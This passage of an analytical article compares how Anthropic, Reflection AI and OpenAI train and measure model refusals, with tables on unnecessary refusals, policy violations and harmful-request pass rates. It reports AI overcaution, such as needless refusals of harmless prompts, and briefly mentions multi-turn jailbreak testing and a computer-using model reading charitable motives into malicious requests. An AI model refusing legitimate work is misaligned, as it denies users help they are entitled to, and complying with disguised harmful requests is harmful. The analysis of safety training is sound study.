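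- If at least one of the two answers broke the policy, the less serious violation won.
- If neither did, the more helpful and less refusing answer won.

Helpfulness therefore counts only between answers that are both within policy. Among the four invented answers from the discussion of the safe-completion formula, the safe high-level answer ranks first, followed by the hard refusal, the borderline answer and the full harmful answer. The product of safety and helpfulness had put the borderline answer first. Anthropic's rule doesn't allow safety to be traded for helpfulness in this way, but it discards information about how much worse one answer is than another, because a narrow loss and a heavy one both count as one lost comparison. A preference model trained on such pairs has to infer from many of them how much worse a serious violation is. The card doesn't report how much weight the preference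 model had in training.

Anthropic also needed a way to tell needless refusals from justified ones without labelling the prompts. It had another model write several answers that were as helpful as possible. A refusal by the model being tested counted as unnecessary if at least one of these reference answers helped without breaking the policy, and as appropriate if none did. The result depends on the reference model's skill, because when that model can't find a safe way to help, a refusal counts as appropriate even if a better answer existed.

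By this measure, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made 45 percent fewer unnecessary refusals than the previous model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new), and 31 percent fewer when it reasoned at length first. The table gives the detailed results, in percent, on prompts outside the training sets.

| Kind of answer | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful and within policy | 24.7 | 35.6 |
| Appropriate refusal | 52.3 | 51.3 |
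| Unnecessary refusal | 22.8 | 12.5 |
| Policy violation | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Per 1,000 prompts, the new model made 103 fewer needless refusals and committed 4 more policy violations. The trade-off looks favorable, although the violation rate tripled and the card doesn't describe how serious the extra violations were. At rates this low, errors by the violation classifier could account for part of the increase.

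Anthropic saw other signs that the model had become more willing to engage. An early version answered ambiguous questions about children more often than previous models had. The company's experts didn't think this raised the risk of real harm much, but they found the overall pattern unacceptable, and the training team corrected it in later versions. When the model operated a computer, it sometimes looked for legitimate motives behind malicious requests.

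Anthropic's later system cards cover many more topics. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports on safeguards, unsupervised work, honesty, reward hacking and the model's possible welfare. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 opens with risks that Anthropic tracks under its policy on catastrophic harm. The two rules from February 2025 may no longer shape the newest models.

### Reflection's pass or fail

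In 2026, Reflection AI released its first open model, the 501-billion-parameter Beam. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company trained two teacher models, one for general ability and one for safety and alignment, and then trained the final model to imitate both.

Reinforcement learning for the safety teacher used a mix of harmless, grey-area and harmful prompts, with five harmful tasks for every harmless one. Safety tasks made up 5 percent of the total training weight. The published scoring rule covers only harmful and harmless prompts. The model passes if it refuses or "pivots" on a harmful prompt, or if it answers a harmless one, and fails otherwise.

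This is nearly a pure binary refusal reward. The grey-area prompts apparently have to count as either harmful or harmless, so the same considerate redirection earns full reward or none depending on the prompt's classification.

Before reinforcement learning, Reflection dropped the tasks that the model already handled reliably, which should leave fewer groups of identical scores, from which the model learns nothing. Besides the final message, the judge sees the plain request behind a disguised jailbreak or, for an agent, the unsafe action. This makes the judge more accurate, but the model being trained sees only the disguised request. If the disguise is good, the model learns to refuse something that looks innocent, and it may then refuse honest users who write similar prompts.

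In every round, Reflection found that reinforcement learning made the safety teacher refuse more harmful requests and answer fewer harmless ones, and that the merging stage partly reversed both changes. Reflection reports these changes as relative percentages, but readers can estimate the underlying rates from the figures for the released model.

| Stage | Harmful requests refused or pivoted (%) | Harmless requests answered (%) |
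|---|---|---|
| After supervised training | about 86 | about 83 |
| After reinforcement learning | about 93 | about 74 |
| Released model | 88.9 | 81.5 |

The released model was a little safer than the supervised one and answered slightly fewer harmless requests. By release, most of the reward's effect on how the model handled harmless requests had disappeared. Because later stages can undo much of a safety reward's effect, even a complete account of a company's reward would not be enough to predict how its product behaves.

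In an early experiment, Reflection raised the safety teacher from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters and kept the data and method the same. Over-refusal fell by 48.7 percent in relative terms, while the pass rate on harmful requests fell by 3.1 percent. The experiment used a preliminary version of Reflection's test, but the comparison is cleaner than most between commercial models. Over-refusal fell without safe completions, so some of the fall in needless refusals between generations of commercial models may also come from size.

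### Refusals and classifiers for the most dangerous subjects

OpenAI still relies on refusal in the highest-risk areas. Its jailbreak tests for Astra cover biology, violence and hacking, and measure how often the model refuses to give unsafe help. In a harder version, an attacker adapts over several turns, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any attempt. This standard is strict because even a small chance of failure adds up over repeated attempts.

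OpenAI therefore also uses separate classifiers to guard against harmful help in normal use, but it leaves them out of these tests to measure the model by itself. OpenAI has trained Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk.

The flag brings back part of the old approach, since the same answer may be allowed for one person and forbidden for another. The harm it does depends on how many innocent people it catches. If one user in 1,000 were malicious, and the flag caught 90 percent of them and 1 percent of everyone else, about 11 in every 12 flagged users would be innocent. These numbers are invented, but any flag for a rare kind of user has this problem, and OpenAI doesn't give the flag's error rates in its account of the training.

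Anthropic made a similar distinction in 2025. Its example of a request that is appropriate to refuse was one for a sarin recipe, which has no helpful answer within the policy. A separate classifier monitored Claude 3.7 Sonnet's visible reasoning as the model wrote it and hid the rest once it detected something potentially harmful. Anthropic also expected that its next model might need stronger protection against weapons misuse, and was speeding up work on targeted classifiers.

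Reflection has fewer options because anyone can download Beam and run it without any filters the company might place around it, so the protection has to be in the model itself. Reflection removed sexual content and sensitive personal data from the pretraining text, and plans filters aimed at individual harms for future models. It rated Beam's effect on biological, chemical, cyber and loss-of-control risks as "Limited", meaning no material increase over comparable open models. The safety of a stronger open model would depend much more on a pass mark for refusing.
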